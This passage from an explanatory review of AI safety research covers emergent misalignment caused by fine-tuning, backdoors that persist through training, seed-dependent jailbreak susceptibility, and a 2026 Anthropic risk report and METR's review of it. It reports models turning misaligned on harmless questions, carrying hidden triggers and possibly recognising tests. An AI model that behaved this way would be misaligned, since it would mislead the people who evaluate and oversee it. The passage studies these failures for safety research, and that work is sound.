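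*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Smaller models can be susceptible to other data, as the Llama result shows. In most cases the model mastered its task before it became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem and kept over 90% of the task performance. The outcome therefore depends on the stopping time as well as the starting point.

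Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that fine-tuning on a small amount of benign data reversed emergent misalignment. If that held generally, good behaviour would seem to have a wide basin of attraction. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. Some runs used risky answers, then safe, then risky again, and others used safe, then risky, then safe. At regular intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and another language model scored the replies.

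The model's apparent resistance to a second misalignment came from a superficial difference between the datasets. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With these datasets, the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then stayed aligned through a second phase of risky advice. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second phase of risky advice could misalign the model again.

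Recovery also depends on what caused the damage. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) misaligned Qwen2.5-32B with three datasets and then fine-tuned it on harmless tasks. Training it to recognise its own writing reduced the misalignment from all three. Another task helped with two of the datasets but had no effect on the misalignment caused by the third, which contained bad medical advice. According to the paper, a task helps only if the harmful training made the model worse at it, and the medical data had made the model better at this second task.

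### The same safety training from 75 starting models

Comparing models trained with different random seeds tests dependence on the starting point more directly, because no one deliberately introduces a fault. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started with 75 pretrained models of one billion parameters each, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three models for each dataset differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same training with the examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models.

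A *jailbreak* is a prompt that wraps a harmful request in wording meant to get past a model's refusals. Chang and colleagues sampled 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreaks and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. They then measured how closely these rates agreed between pairs of models, with a correction for sampling noise:

| What the two models share, besides safety training | Average correlation |
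|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Which jailbreaks worked depended a good deal on the pretrained model that safety training started from, but hardly at all on the order of the safety examples. The most effective of 91 attack templates on a model stayed the same in 67% of cases after a repeat of the safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. A model's answers to 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough to identify which of the 75 pretraining runs it came from in 98% of cases. The pretraining data mattered more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for about half of the variation between models.

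A language model graded the answers, and a consistent grading error could have inflated the agreement between models that shared a starting point. To check for this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. Their labels showed a similar difference, though with a wide margin of error. Replacing the safety data with examples from other public datasets also left the difference almost unchanged.

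The outcome depends on tiny rounding differences during pretraining as well as on the initial weights. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice, with the same initial weights and data order but on different hardware from the original. Graphics processors do not round every calculation identically on every run. After safety training, the two new models agreed with the original and with each other barely more than models from different seeds did.

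Larger models may depend less on the random seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of models trained from different seeds throughout training. The predictions first converged and then diverged. They slowly converged again in larger models, but never did in smaller ones. Predictions also agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones. Chang and colleagues saw no steady trend with size over a narrower range. The correlation between runs on the same data was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at one billion.

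### Passing tests close to the training data

Tests that resemble the training data show that the model behaves well on similar inputs, which is a local result like the one linearisation gives at an equilibrium. As with the oscillators, random testing gives no assurance about inputs outside the sampled distribution, and it can easily miss rare inputs, such as prompts that contain a trigger.

A model can also pass one kind of test and fail another. Rao and colleagues ran a standard jailbreak test on their misaligned models and saw no strong sign of a problem, because the models still handled harmful requests much as before. The misalignment appeared in their answers to harmless questions.

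The Llama experiment shows the same for repairs. After the risky financial training, the researchers added a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to make it more honest. Two versions of this method raised its honesty score from 46% to 79% and 75%, above the original model's 56%. Yet 24% and 21% of its answers to the other questions were still misaligned, which an evaluator who measured only honesty would have missed.

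### Explanations that need no topology

Nobody has found a topological obstruction in these experiments, such as the conserved quantities that cut some ReLU networks off from their best weights. In most of Huang and colleagues' runs, the backdoor disappeared once the fine-tuning data changed, so the weight space did not prevent its removal.

A lack of training signal is enough to explain how a backdoor can survive, as in the two-weight model. Every value of b in that model gives the same loss, so b is a flat direction and training leaves it where it started. Flat directions could also explain why models with the same safety training have different weak spots, as could multiple attractors like those in the double well. A training run may also stop before a slow correction is complete.

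Further experiments could help distinguish these cases. If the trigger is in the training data and the loss still settles well above its lowest possible value, the model may be in the basin of a worse minimum. If the loss reaches its lowest possible value and the model still misbehaves on other inputs, the training data did not determine its behaviour there. Showing that there is a topological obstruction would require a proof about the shape of the space.

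### How much a developer can show

Developers of the strongest models face the same difficulty, but do not know whether their models have a fault. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report in August 2026 covering February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

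Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It makes a weaker claim about misalignment that depends on context, as a backdoor does, arguing only that the expected harm is low. It acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

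In October, METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

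The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. For an earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had also used its own measurements and preliminary results from unreleased tests. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Because those conclusions rest mainly on what the models could not yet do, they give little assurance about a more capable model trained with the same methods.
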